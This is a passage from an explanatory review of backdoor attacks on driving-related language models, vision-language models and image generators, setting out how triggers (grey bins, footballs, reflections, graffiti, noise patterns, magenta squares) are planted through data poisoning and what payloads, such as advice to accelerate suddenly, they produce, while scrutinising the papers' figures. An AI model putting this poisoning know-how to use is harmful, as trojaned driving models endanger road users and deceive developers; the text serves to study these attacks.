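| GPT-3.5, highway | 95.1% | 13.1% | 100% | 78.0% |
| GPT-3.5, nuScenes | 78.0% | 12.0% | 72.0% | 64.0% |
| LLaMA2, highway | 74.2% | 22.6% | 100% | 93.5% |
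| LLaMA2, nuScenes | 86.0% | 16.0% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| PaLM2, highway | 100% | 42.0% | 99.2% | 80.6% |
| PaLM2, nuScenes | 36.0% | 2.0% | 74.0% | 70.0% |

The paper's abstract puts the success rate of this attack above 65%, which is true of five rows but not of PaLM2 on nuScenes. The attack also greatly reduces accuracy in some cases, such as the highway task, where the trojaned GPT-3.5 was 22 points less accurate than a cleanly fine-tuned one. But a developer who downloaded the model might have no clean version to compare it with, and would see that it did better than the original GPT-3.5 (78.0% against 68.8%).

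The wording of the answers is a bigger weakness. Anyone who read an explanation mentioning a "law of gray-trash-bin-in-front" would suspect tampering, and the near-miss training examples taught the model to mention this law for harmless objects too. An ordinary test with a blue bin could therefore produce an answer that names the trigger.

The experiment also used written descriptions of nuScenes scenes, into which an LLM inserted a bin, rather than camera images of a real bin. In a car, the software that describes the scene would have to detect the bin and mention its colour before the language model could respond to it.

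When the prompt includes retrieved examples, the attacker combines a scenario and a phrase. The example they add to the database reaches the correct decision but contains the words "Arcane parlance" and a distinctive detail, such as a red Mazda CX-5 with its hazard lights on. When the car meets a similar Mazda, the search program retrieves this example, which puts the phrase in the prompt. The example would not affect a clean model, so the attacker needs both a poisoned database and trojaned weights.

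The search program represents each description as a list of numbers, called a vector, and picks the stored one with the highest cosine similarity. For a current scene a and a stored scene b, this is:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Unusual details help the attacker because few other records share them. With the Mazda, the attack succeeded in 95% to 100% of highway cases. With the more ordinary grey bin, it succeeded in 11 of 31 nuScenes cases (35.5%), although it worked whenever the search program retrieved a poisoned example.

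That database held only three poisoned examples and 25 ordinary ones, so a random choice would have picked a poisoned one in 11% of cases. In a database with thousands of street scenes, many more ordinary records could be retrieved instead of the poisoned ones when the bin appears. The Mazda should still stand out, and an attacker can arrange for one to stop in front of the victim.

Jiao and colleagues followed one attack through to a physical action, but in a simulated home, where a household robot put a knife on a bed. The driving figures count the decisions written by the models rather than any collisions that would follow.

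### A football or a balloon in view

In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) replaced the written description with an image containing the trigger. Their attack, BadVLMDriver, uses an everyday object as the trigger: a traffic cone, a balloon, a football, a rose or a fire hydrant. The payload is advice to brake or accelerate suddenly. As in BALD, the attacker controls all the training and supplies the finished weights.

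The attackers started with 3,000 front-camera images from nuScenes. They used an image-editing diffusion model to add the trigger object to each image, with written instructions such as "Add a traffic cone in the street". The clean VLM then described the safe action for the edited image, and an LLM replaced that action with the payload but kept the rest of the answer. If the VLM had advised slowing down for a football beside a yellow car, the new answer would still mention the yellow car but advise sudden acceleration.

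Each edited image had a "replay", which was the original image with the clean model's own answer. Training minimised a weighted sum:

loss = −α × Σ log P(payload answer | edited image) − (1 − α) × Σ log P(ordinary answer | original image)

The weight α sets the balance between the trojan and ordinary behaviour, and values between 1/6 and 2/3 worked best. The replays resemble the unchanged red lights that Ding and colleagues used, except that each replay matches a poisoned image in everything but the trigger. Without the replays, the model gave the payload for every image in the football test, even those without a football. When the payload was a single fixed sentence instead of the LLM's varied answers, the model advised acceleration for 83% of images without a football.

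Ni and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two general VLMs that they prompted to act as the driver of a car. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5 on 1,000 further nuScenes images, to which the image editor again added the triggers. The false activation rate is the share of unedited images that produced the payload.

| Trigger | ASR, braking | False activations, braking | ASR, acceleration | False activations, acceleration |
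|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 89.3% | 3.7% | 87.6% | 1.6% |
| Balloon | 80.4% | 0.3% | 89.5% | 1.1% |
| Football | 70.5% | 1.1% | 65.2% | 0.5% |
| Rose | 67.6% | 1.9% | 70.1% | 1.8% |
| Fire hydrant | 65.3% | 0.9% | 57.8% | 2.1% |

MiniGPT-4 was somewhat harder to attack, with success rates between 57% and 79%. Ni and colleagues suggest this is because its language model stayed frozen during fine-tuning, while LLaVA's could change.

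If a car consulted the model once a second, a false activation rate of 0.5% would produce about 18 unprompted instructions to accelerate suddenly per hour. Errors on consecutive frames would probably cluster, so there would be fewer separate incidents, but a test drive of a few hours might well expose the fault. The cone has the highest false activation rate for braking, possibly because some of the unedited street scenes already contained real cones.

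Ni and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5 on real photographs, some their own and some from the internet. The model advised sudden acceleration for 92 of the 100 that showed people holding a red balloon. Because these photographs were unedited, LLaVA cannot have learned only to recognise traces of image editing. That possibility remained open for BadDreamer, whose riders were all edited into the frames. A matching set of photographs without the balloon would have made the evidence stronger, because the false activation rates all come from nuScenes.

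The results for the cone and football are less certain because they come from 25 photographs each. One of the published rates for acceleration, 65%, is impossible with 25 photographs, since 16 successes would be 64% and 17 would be 68%. The paper's headline claim also pairs the 92% success rate with a false activation rate of 0.3%, but the 0.3% comes from a comparison of training methods on nuScenes. The main results give 1.1% for the same trigger and payload.

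The trojaned LLaVA scored within half a point of the clean one on two general visual question answering tests. Ni and colleagues did not compare the models' ordinary driving advice in the same way, and did not test the trojan in a moving car or a closed-loop simulator.

### Reflections that lengthen the answer

In May 2025, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, described a payload that leaves the decision alone and tries to delay it. The trigger is a faint reflection of a bicycle, a bus or another object, such as a car's window might show. The attackers poison the fine-tuning data by blending a reflection image into the camera image:

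x_triggered = x + α × (x_R ⊗ k), with α between 0.1 and 0.3

Here x is the original image, x_R is the reflected object, and k is a filter that makes the object look like a reflection. The attackers begin each matching answer with a long, irrelevant passage, either a funny story or a notice that the model needs updating, and then give the correct answer.

The training data were DriveLM's questions and answers about nuScenes scenes, each with images from six cameras. Liu and colleagues altered the front image in 10% of the training examples and fine-tuned two models, Qwen2-VL with two billion parameters and LLaMA-Adapter with seven billion. They counted an attack as successful if the model produced the long opening.

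The trojan was unreliable at this poisoning rate. With the update notice, the ASR ranged from 12% to 46% for Qwen2-VL and from 22% to 43% for LLaMA-Adapter, depending on the reflected object. The ASR was lower with the funny story, which three of the six objects almost never triggered in Qwen2-VL. For a bicycle reflection and the update notice, LLaMA-Adapter's ASR was 3% with 5% of the data altered, 43% with 10%, and 71% with 20%. The exact figures are doubtful because the published results for the two openings are identical to two decimal places at every rate except 10%.

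Liu and colleagues measured the extra text the attack produced but did not time the answers. In one test, LLaMA-Adapter's answers averaged 177 words without the reflection of a motorbike and 229 with it. Only 28% of the triggered answers contained the funny story. If the rest kept their usual length, the answers with the story were about 186 words longer, roughly double the usual length.

Suppose the model generates 50 tokens per second and an average word takes 1.3 tokens. The extra 186 words would then take 4.8 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 67 m. But the ordinary answer of 177 words would already take 4.6 seconds. A car that waited for it before braking would be unsafe even without a trojan, so urgent braking would have to come from a faster part of the system.

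The attack would matter more in a system that normally gets a short answer. The irrelevant text comes before the decision, so software that reads the answer as it appears would still have to wait. Limiting the answer's length would end the delay but might cut off the decision, so the car would need a safe default.

Liu and colleagues report that the trojan hardly affects the quality of the answers. Their results support this more for LLaMA-Adapter, whose quality score stayed between 70 and 73 out of 100 in the main tests, than for Qwen2-VL, whose score ranged from 25 to 72. They did not publish a rate of false activations, which would be important because real windscreens reflect many objects and the trojan also responded to reflections unlike those in its training data. A model trained on one object sometimes reacted to another, and one trained on front-camera reflections still produced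 the long opening in 37% of tests with the rear camera, compared with 43% for the front. All the reflections were digital, and the researchers did not test the attack on a moving car.

### Graffiti and a question in Chinese

*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents GLA, an attack that combines an image trigger with a text trigger. The image trigger is graffiti that a diffusion model paints on walls and other flat surfaces in the camera image. The text trigger is a translation of the question to the model, for example from English into Chinese. The triggered model begins its answer with preset text. Wang and colleagues describe the attack as data poisoning during fine-tuning, in which small added matrices learn the trojan while the original weights stay frozen.

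The victim model is called DriveVLM, but the citation is for a compact question-answering model by Gopalkrishnan, Greer and Trivedi, not the better-known driving system of that name. The model comes in two sizes, Base with 235 million parameters and Large with 769 million, and both answer questions from the DriveLM dataset.

The paper claims an average ASR of 90% with no false positives on the Large model, "even at low 2.5% poisoning rates". The results by poisoning rate show what the average contains:

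| Model | ASR at 2.5% | ASR at 5% | ASR at 10% | Average ASR | False positives at 2.5%, 5% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 75% | 85% | 100% | 86.67% | 0%, 0%, 0.56% |
| Large | 75% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 0%, 0%, 0% |

The ASR at a poisoning rate of 2.5% is therefore 75%, and 90% is the average over three separately trained models. The abstract differs again, giving an ASR of 90% at a poisoning rate of 10%, for which the table gives 100%.

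Wang and colleagues do not state how many triggered examples they tested. Every success rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests 20 examples or a multiple of 20. With 20 examples, the 75% success rate would mean 15 successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 89%. Differences in success rate between poisoning rates, or between the two models, could then easily be due to chance.

The Base model's false positive rates for GLA and the attacks it was compared with fit 195 clean examples at a poisoning rate of 2.5%, 190 at 5% and 180 at 10%, as if the researchers had split a test set of 200 in the same proportions as the training data. But that split would leave only five triggered examples at 2.5%, and five cannot produce a rate of 75%. If there were about 195 clean examples, zero false positives would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

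Most of the effect comes from translating the question. On the Large model, the translated question alone had an average ASR of 95% as a trigger, compared with 12% for graffiti alone. At a poisoning rate of 2.5%, the translated question alone reached 95%, while the two triggers together reached 75%. On the Base model, graffiti alone reached 65% at a poisoning rate of 10%, but no more than 15% at the lower rates.

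The translated question may be an even simpler trigger than it appears. The victim's language model is T5, whose standard vocabulary was built for English, French, German and Romanian. If Wang and colleagues used that vocabulary, the model would have received most Chinese characters as the same "unknown" symbol, which is very easy to learn as a trigger.

The trigger is harder to use on the road. An attacker can paint a wall, but the car's own software normally writes the questions, and there would be no reason for it to switch languages. A passenger might speak Chinese to the car, but then the text half of the trigger would be present in every conversation with a Chinese-speaking owner. The clean test examples contained neither half of the trigger, so the reported false positives do not show how often a Chinese question would activate the trojan without the graffiti. Wang and colleagues did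 not photograph real graffiti or test the model in a simulator.

They also argue that the trojan improves the model. On the Large version, BLEU-1, which counts single words, rose from 57.1 to between 58.7 and 67.2. Two other text measures, ROUGE-L and CIDEr, fell at every poisoning rate on both models, but a developer who checked only BLEU-1 would find nothing wrong. The attacks used for comparison also raised BLEU-1 in most cases, so the gain may come from differences in training rather than from GLA's triggers.

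In all of these attacks, the attacker must choose the payload before training. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed that limit in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, for VLMs that describe general photographs. They pasted a different small picture into the corner of each poisoned image and replaced the caption with a description of the small picture. The model learned to describe whatever appeared in that corner and ignore the rest. The attacker can later choose a new false description and compute faint noise for which a vision encoder gives similar output to a small picture matching that description. The method has not been tested on driving, where an attacker would need access to the camera's data to add the noise to the digital image.

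### From a sentence to a manoeuvre

The success rates in these experiments are all measured on the VLM's text output. In the systems that Ni and colleagues have in mind, the VLM makes a high-level decision a few times in a journey or a few times a second, and a much faster conventional planner turns it into steering, throttle and braking. A dangerous sentence can change the car's motion only through that planner.

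The software must first extract an action from the model's answer. This is simple for BALD's nuScenes models, which choose from five options, such as "Acceleration" and "Deceleration". Free-text advice may be ambiguous, and an irrelevant opening like GLA's may contain no action. Some models, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo, also produce the path, and a trojan that changed only the explanation might not change the path.

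The planner may then reject the action if it has an independent record of a pedestrian ahead, as Waymo's validation layer might. It would offer less protection against a payload that is dangerous for a reason the planner does not check, such as a turn into a closed road.

Whether a false instruction causes a collision depends largely on timing. Suppose a car travels at 30 km/h and can brake at 7 m/s². If it brakes at once, it stops in about 5 m. If it follows a false instruction to accelerate at 2 m/s² for one second and then brakes, it needs about 17 m. It would still stop in time for a child 20 m ahead, provided that the next instruction is correct, but it would hit a child 12 m ahead. It would hit the closer child even if it only kept the same speed for that second, because it would need about 13 m to stop.

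The rates per image therefore do not translate directly into rates per encounter. LLaVA advised acceleration for 65.2% of images with a football. If three successive answers were independent, all three would be wrong in about 28% of encounters. In practice, successive frames would look alike, so the errors would tend to occur together. As with BadDreamer, only a closed-loop test could show whether the model would recover in time, and none of the four driving attacks on language models and VLMs has a published closed-loop collision rate.

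### Percentages and absolute counts

Papers on trojans usually report a poisoning rate, but the absolute number of poisoned examples may matter more to an outsider who has to slip them into somebody else's dataset. The two measures can give very different impressions of an attack, as a comparison with earlier attacks shows.

| Attack | Altered examples with the payload | Share of the training data |
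|---|---|---|
| BALD, grey bin | 42 | about 37% |
| BadVLMDriver | 3,000 | 50% |
| Braking car (Messaoud and colleagues) | about 1,600 | 5% |
| BadDreamer | 1,707 | about 5% |

The share for BALD is an estimate that assumes the 50 nuScenes scenes set aside for ordinary training supplied one example each, to which the attackers added the 42 poisoned examples and 21 near misses. By this estimate, BALD poisoned a far larger share of the training data than BadDreamer did, but it used about one fortieth as many poisoned examples.

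In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number or the percentage of poisoned documents predicts success. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models more text, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant. If the percentage were decisive, the largest dataset would have needed about 43 times as many as the smallest. They found the same pattern in smaller fine-tuning experiments.

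Suppose that 300 poisoned examples are enough to plant a trojan. They make up 3% of a dataset of 10,000 examples but only 0.03% of a dataset of a million. If the number needed stays at 300, collecting more clean data does not protect the developer, and it makes the poisoned examples harder to find by random inspection. A reviewer who checked 1,000 random examples would expect to find 30 poisoned ones in the smaller dataset but an average of only 0.3 in the larger one, and so might well find none there.

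The driving experiments cannot confirm this pattern, because none held the number of poisoned examples fixed while changing the amount of clean data. When Liu and colleagues raised the poisoning rate from 5% to 20%, the number of poisoned examples also rose fourfold, so either the rate or the number could explain the stronger trojan. Visual triggers may behave differently from text triggers. Unlike a fixed phrase, a football varies in size, lighting and position, so the model may need many examples to recognise it. Fleet data may also contain real footballs paired with ordinary responses. These would weaken the trojan, and their number would grow with the dataset.

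## Image generators that contaminate synthetic training data

Real recordings of footballs can weaken a football trojan only if the fleet often encounters footballs. For a tornado, a flooded junction or an unusual road sign, a developer may have a handful of recordings or none. Waiting for more is slow, and staging a hazard such as a child running into the road is dangerous. Developers such as Waymo and Wayve therefore generate the missing scenes.

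A generator has the most influence over the classes for which the developer has the fewest real pictures. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) notes that GTSRB, a widely used collection of German traffic signs, has 210 training pictures of the 20 km/h sign and 2,250 of the 50 km/h sign. A developer who wanted equal numbers would have to generate 2,040 pictures of the 20 km/h sign, and about 91% of that class would then be synthetic.

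Suppose a trojaned generator puts a small mark on one in ten of the 20 km/h signs it produces. The training set then contains 204 marked pictures, almost as many as the 210 real pictures of that sign, and no other class has the mark. A classifier trained on this set can learn to associate the mark with 20 km/h. If someone later puts the mark on an 80 km/h sign, the classifier may read it as 20 km/h. The attacker needs no access to the classifier, its training code or the developer's own recordings.

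The mark is both the generator's payload and the classifier's trigger. Deleting the generator after use would not remove the trojan from the classifier, which has already learned to respond to the mark. Testing the classifier on more pictures from the same generator would not reveal the problem, because the marked pictures have the correct label and the classifier gets them right.

### Triggers in a generator's random input

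Early trojans in image generators could not contaminate a dataset in this way without further help from the attacker. *BAAAN* (Salem, Sautter and colleagues, 2020) presented the first backdoor attack on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers into a picture. A GAN's generator normally trains against one discriminator. The attack added a second, which compared the generator's triggered outputs with pictures the attacker had chosen.

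The trigger was a value of −100 in the last position of the input list. It made a generator of handwritten digits produce only the digits 0 to 4. When the trigger was absent, picture quality changed by at most about 2% on three datasets. The numbers in the list normally come from a standard normal distribution, which gives a value beyond ±6 only about twice in a billion draws, so the trojan will never activate unless somebody enters the −100 on purpose.

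*The Devil is in the GAN* (Rawat, Levacher and Sinn, 2021) showed that ordinary sampling must have zero probability of choosing the trigger if the attacker wants the generator to produce only normal pictures in ordinary use and the payload is a picture that never occurs in the normal data. Otherwise, ordinary use could produce the payload. The trigger can still look like a typical list of random numbers, because any exact list has zero probability under a continuous distribution.

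In practice, inputs very close to the trigger also produce abnormal images, but these inputs are too rare to matter. When Rawat and colleagues drew a million samples from each of their trojaned generators, none resembled the payload. They also altered StyleGAN, a large generator of human faces, so that one chosen input produced a stop sign. They used the sign only as an example of an image unlike a face, and did not train any driving software on it.

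Their paper also contains an early warning that a company that discovered such a trojan might have to prove that no payload had entered the training sets it had augmented with synthetic data, or else scrap the applications built on them.

### Shifting the noise in a diffusion model

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs for generating images. In 2023, *TrojDiff*, by Chen, Song and Li, described what it called the first trojan attack on diffusion models.

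A diffusion model learns from pictures to which the training procedure has added noise in T small steps. An ordinary step is:

x_t = √α_t × x_{t−1} + √(1 − α_t) × ε

Here x_{t−1} is the picture before the step and x_t is the picture after it. The noise ε contains one random value, drawn from a standard normal distribution, for each colour value in the picture. The number α_t sets how much of the picture remains after the step. It is slightly below 1, so each step fades the picture a little and adds a little noise.

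The trojaned step shrinks the noise and adds a shift:

x_t = √α_t × x_{t−1} + √(1 − α_t) × γε + k_t × μ

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the noise. The shift is μ = (1 − γ) × δ, where δ is the trigger picture, and k_t sets how much of the shift to add at step t. In the main experiments δ was a picture of Hello Kitty and γ was 0.6.

The steps add up to a formula that leads directly from the original picture, x_0, to any step. With ᾱ_t as the product of all the α values up to step t, the ordinary and trojaned versions are:

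x_t = √ᾱ_t × x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) × ε

x_t = √ᾱ_t × x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) × (γε + μ)

x_0 is a normal training picture in the ordinary version and the attacker's target in the trojaned version. By the last step, ᾱ_t is close to zero and almost nothing of x_0 remains. The normal picture has become pure noise, ε, while the target has become γε + μ, which is weaker noise with a faint trigger picture in it.

In both cases, the model learns to predict ε from the noisy picture and the step number. To generate a new picture, it starts from noise and removes its predicted ε step by step. During training, the shift appeared only in noisy versions of the target, so the model can use it to identify the target. When generation starts from shifted noise, the prediction moves the picture slightly towards the target. The next picture still contains most of the shift, so later steps continue in the same direction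 until the shift has faded and the target remains.

The clue becomes obvious when the noise is averaged over a whole picture. If the trigger were plain white, which has the value 1 everywhere, and γ were 0.6, the starting noise would average 0.4 instead of 0. A single value of 0.4 is unremarkable, but a picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and their average in ordinary noise has a standard deviation of only 0.018. An average of 0.4 is therefore about 22 standard deviations from zero.

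The attack worked well on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. With the Hello Kitty trigger, a classifier recognised 90.1% of the CIFAR-10 outputs as the target class, horses. The same classifier recognised only 90.0% of real horse pictures, so a much higher score was unlikely. When the target was a handwritten 8, which neither dataset contains, the average ASR was at least 98%. Outputs without the trigger stayed close to normal quality. On CIFAR-10, their FID rose from 4.60 to at most 4.81 with the standard sampling method.

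### Who draws the noise

A developer who generates driving scenes draws the noise on the company's own computers, usually for thousands of pictures in a row. The attacker cannot add the Hello Kitty trigger image to that noise, and ordinary noise will never contain the resulting shift by chance. Chen, Song and Li also used a modified denoising formula that accounts for the shift at every step, so their attacker must control the sampling program as well as the starting noise.

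Rawat and colleagues suggested a way to avoid part of this problem. A computer's random number generator starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. An attacker could publish the model with example code that fixes the seed, and choose a trigger that occurs in the resulting sequence. A developer who copied the code would produce the payload without knowing it. But this would add perhaps one bad picture to a large dataset, which is unlikely to affect a classifier trained on it.

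An attacker who ran the generator as an online service would control the noise completely, but could then deliver altered images without needing a trojan. A trojan triggered by the noise is therefore a poor tool for contaminating driving data. Aiken and colleagues make the same objection to earlier attacks on diffusion models and argue that a useful attack has to activate during ordinary sampling.

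### A pattern in ordinary outputs

*Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, December 2025) describes an image generator that adds a hidden pattern whenever a user asks for the target class, with no secret input needed. If the target class is "airplane", for example, a request for an airplane produces a correct picture of one with the pattern in it.

The attack has three stages. In the first, called trigger registry, the attacker adds the trigger pattern to the training pictures of the target class, airplanes, leaves the labels and all other classes unchanged, and trains the diffusion model normally. The model learns the pattern as part of what an airplane looks like. In the second, trigger manifestation, the victim downloads the model and generates pictures of every class, and the pattern appears in the airplanes. In the third, downstream transfer, the victim trains a classifier on these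 pictures, and the classifier learns to associate the pattern with airplanes. The attacker can then add the pattern to a picture of anything else to make the classifier label it an airplane.

For CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues trained the generator from scratch and mixed its pictures with an equal number of real ones. They compared the result with ordinary poisoning, in which the attacker puts the pattern directly into the classifier's training data. The pattern should appear in 5% of the classifier's training data when the attacker marked all the target pictures, and in 2.5% when the attacker marked half. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), the share of marked test pictures that the classifier assigned to the target class.

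| Pattern | Direct, 5% | Through generator, all marked | Direct, 2.5% | Through generator, half marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 96.8% | 99.6% | 91.4% | 76.3% |
| LC | 67.3% | 72.2% | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| Narcissus | 98.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% | 58.6% |
| COMBAT | 97.7% | 75.0% | 93.3% | 63.5% |
| U-COMBAT | 97.7% | 79.8% | 93.3% | 65.2% |

SIG, a pattern of regular stripes, passed through the generator without loss when every target picture contained it. Narcissus and COMBAT depend on finer detail, which the generator copied less accurately. U-COMBAT, a smoother version of COMBAT that Lu and colleagues designed to survive the copying, gained only two to five percentage points. The direct results for COMBAT and U-COMBAT are identical to two decimal places while their accuracies on unmarked pictures differ, so one pair may be a transcription error.

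Marking only half the target pictures weakened the attack more through the generator than in direct poisoning. A generator trained on airplanes with and without stripes may draw the stripes faintly or inconsistently, rather than at full strength in half of its outputs. This problem would probably be worse for an outsider who contributes a few pictures to someone else's generator, so the attack suits someone who trains and publishes the generator.

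A classifier trained on real pictures alone reached an accuracy of 93.8%. Adding the contaminated synthetic data raised this to between 94.2% and 94.6%, depending on the pattern and on how many target pictures the attacker had marked. Pictures from a clean generator raised it to 94.5%, so accuracy gave almost no sign of the trojan. The trojan may be more visible in the quality scores than the paper suggests. The FID stayed within half a point of the clean generator's 9.0, but for the stripes a second measure, the inception score, rose from 10.0 to 16.0, which might prompt a developer to take a closer look.

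### Adding the pattern to an existing generator

Few attackers have the resources to train a large image generator from scratch, so Lu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used open model. They put the fine-tuning time at about one hour, compared with hundreds of GPU-hours for training a comparable model. The target class was golf balls, one of ten classes taken from ImageNet.

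Plain fine-tuning failed, with an attack success rate of 2.5% for COMBAT. Stable Diffusion compresses images before adding noise, which blurs fine patterns, and denoising tends to smooth away what remains. The attackers therefore replaced COMBAT with the smoother U-COMBAT and added penalties that force the model to treat marked and unmarked golf balls differently in both the early and late denoising steps. With all their changes, the attack success rate reached 46.5%.

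The most important change was to keep training the model on unmarked pictures of the other classes. Without this training, the pattern spread to all ten classes and the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 0.2%. This is expected, because a classifier can't use a pattern that appears in every class to distinguish between them.

Stripes reached 63.7% through the fine-tuned model, close to the 66.8% for a generator trained from scratch on similar images. For U-COMBAT, the figures were 46.5% and 51.6%. But the comparison favours fine-tuning, because Lu and colleagues used stronger patterns to test the classifiers in the fine-tuning experiments. They describe the increase as slight, but U-COMBAT's strength rose from 10 to 25 on the 255-point colour scale. At equal strength, the fine-tuned attack might do noticeably worse.

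In another test, each class had five real pictures and 800 generated ones. A developer with very few recordings of a hazard would be in a similar position. The generated pictures raised accuracy on ordinary pictures by more than 10%, but the classifier still picked up the trojan. Developers with little real data therefore gain the most from a generator but have the least data to check it against.

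None of these experiments used driving data. All of the patterns were digital and most covered the whole picture, so an attacker on the road would find them about as hard to use as the faint noise of Jiang and colleagues. Stripes on a sign might be easier to print than computed noise, but Lu and colleagues did not test printed patterns.

### Triggers in the picture that guides the generator

Developers who generate driving scenes usually want to choose where objects such as pedestrians and parked vans appear. Some image generators therefore accept a guiding picture, such as an edge map or depth map. ControlNet is a popular add-on that lets Stable Diffusion do this. It keeps the main model frozen and trains a second network to steer the denoising.

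Lapid and Dubin (2025), in *Losing Control*, put the trigger in the guiding picture, so the attacker again doesn't need to control the noise. They pasted their company's logo into the corner of a photograph, extracted the edges, and paired the edge map with a fixed pornographic image. After training on such pairs, ControlNet was meant to produce that image whenever the logo's outline appeared in the edge map. An output counted as a success if one network classified it as pornographic and another, CLIP, scored it as similar enough to the target image.

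They used ImageNet photographs and CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, with two versions of Stable Diffusion. The table gives the ASR.

| Dataset and model | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 91% | 100% | 89% |
| ImageNet, Stable Diffusion 2 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| CelebA-HQ, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| CelebA-HQ, Stable Diffusion 2 | 98% | 74% | 92% |

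The last row is odd, because the attack worked better with 1% of the data poisoned than with 5%. With 100 test pictures, chance in their selection can't explain the difference, since the 95% confidence intervals are about 93% to 99% for the higher figure and 65% to 82% for the lower. A typing error is also unlikely, because other measurements were also worse at 5%. The average CLIP similarity of the triggered outputs was 0.82 at 1%, 0.61 at 5% and 0.77 at 10%.

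The most likely explanation is variation between training runs. Each training set had only 1,000 pictures, so the attacker poisoned ten at the 1% rate and 50 at the 5% rate. With so few, the result can depend heavily on which pictures the attacker alters and when training stops. Lapid and Dubin ended a run early if the attack succeeded on all 50 validation pictures, and they report no repeated runs. ImageNet with Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows a smaller reversal, from 100% to 89%. The results show that ten poisoned pictures can be enough, but not how the ASR depends on the poisoning rate.

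It is also unclear how well the trojan is hidden. Lapid and Dubin describe outputs generated without the logo as indistinguishable from those of an unpoisoned model, but they publish quality scores only for poisoned models and do not report how often the payload appeared without the logo.

Developers would soon notice a pornographic picture among street scenes, so an attacker targeting autonomous driving would need a subtler payload. The attacker would also need a trigger, such as a certain arrangement of parked cars, that occurs naturally in the developer's own scene layouts. Both requirements are extrapolations from an experiment on portraits and everyday objects.

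### Traffic signs with a magenta square

Aiken and colleagues tested their attack, TEMPO-Diffusion, on road signs in a paper that appeared in June 2026. The attack keeps the trigger in the noise but makes it small enough that ordinary noise resembles it fairly often. The attacker therefore only has to publish the model, and some of the pictures that the victim generates will contain the payload by chance.

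The trigger occupies a 4-by-4 patch of the noise and appears during only part of the denoising, which runs from step 1,000 (pure noise) down to step 0. In the main setting, the model trains on normal pictures above step 750. From step 750 down, its training target for the victim class is a picture with the payload, and the noise contains the trigger between steps 750 and 250. Training also pairs the same trigger with all the other classes, but with normal targets, so the model learns to respond to it only when the user asks for the victim class.

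The patch size affects how often the payload appears in ordinary victim-class outputs. In GTSRB, the rate was about 15% with a 4-by-4 trigger and about 1% with an 8-by-8 trigger, probably because random noise is much less likely to resemble a larger pattern. A trigger confined to the last 500 steps mostly failed because the main features of the picture had already formed.

The payload is a magenta square of 8 by 8 pixels in the middle of the region that the model fills in. Aiken and colleagues chose magenta so that software could count the squares, and note that a real attacker could use something less visible. They tried three versions:

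- In the all-to-one version, a request for the victim class sometimes returns a different sign with the square on it. The picture keeps the label of the requested class, so the classifier learns that the square means that class, whatever the sign shows.
- The one-to-one version always returns the same wrong sign, and aims to affect only one kind of sign.
- The same-class version returns the correct sign with the square, so the label is right.

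The experiments used GTSRB, which has 43 classes, and CALISA, a new collection of 40 classes of American and Canadian signs. The researchers generated 1,000 pictures per class and trained a standard classifier on them. They used two sampling methods, DDPM and DDIM, which is faster because it skips many of the denoising steps. In the table, the payload rate is the share of ordinary victim-class outputs that contain the square, and the ASR is the attack success rate against the classifier on test pictures.

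| Dataset and version | Payload rate, DDPM | ASR, DDPM | Payload rate, DDIM | ASR, DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, all-to-one | 6.2% | 98.5% | 7.8% | 79.0% |
| GTSRB, one-to-one | 22.3% | 80.3% | 21.9% | 98.5% |
| GTSRB, same-class | 11.5% | 28.4% | 10.9% | 17.6% |
| CALISA, all-to-one | 18.4% | 86.9% | 14.8% | 96.5% |
| CALISA, one-to-one | 2.7% | 100% | 3.9% | 53.8% |
| CALISA, same-class | 11.7% | 64.4% | 13.3% | 28.6% |

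Classifiers trained on clean data gave the attacker's answer in less than 4% of cases, so the square had an effect in every version. Accuracy on normal signs fell by at most 2.2 percentage points, and by less than one point with CALISA.

The all-to-one attack on GTSRB with DDPM succeeded at a payload rate of 6.2%, which means about 62 poisoned pictures in a training set of 43,000, or 0.14%. This fits the finding of Souly and colleagues that the absolute number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share. The trigger, a bright square in a fixed position, is also about the easiest pattern for a classifier to learn, and a less visible one would probably need more examples.

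A reviewer who looked at 50 random pictures from the whole set would probably see none of the 62. One who looked at 50 from the victim class would find three on average and miss them all only about 4% of the time. In the all-to-one version, these pictures also show the wrong sign for their label. In the same-class version the labels are correct, but the ASR was much lower, presumably because a classifier that can recognise the sign itself relies less on the square.

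Aiken and colleagues write that the attacker determines how often the payload appears. This control seems loose, since the same trigger size and timing gave rates from 2.7% to 22.3% in the table. A higher rate also did not reliably mean a stronger attack. For the one-to-one version on CALISA, the two sampling methods had similar payload rates, but the ASR was 100% with one and 53.8% with the other. The paper reports no repeated runs for the classifiers, so chance in training may explain some of these differences.

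The one-to-one attack was also less successful than its high figures suggest, because the classifier often misread other kinds of sign that the square was supposed to leave unaffected. The researchers conclude that the attack is not yet suitable for targeting one kind of sign, though it works in the all-to-one version. Trigger reconstruction, a defence that searches a model for its hidden trigger, usually found a working trigger in the sign generators, but only after a computationally intensive search of each class.

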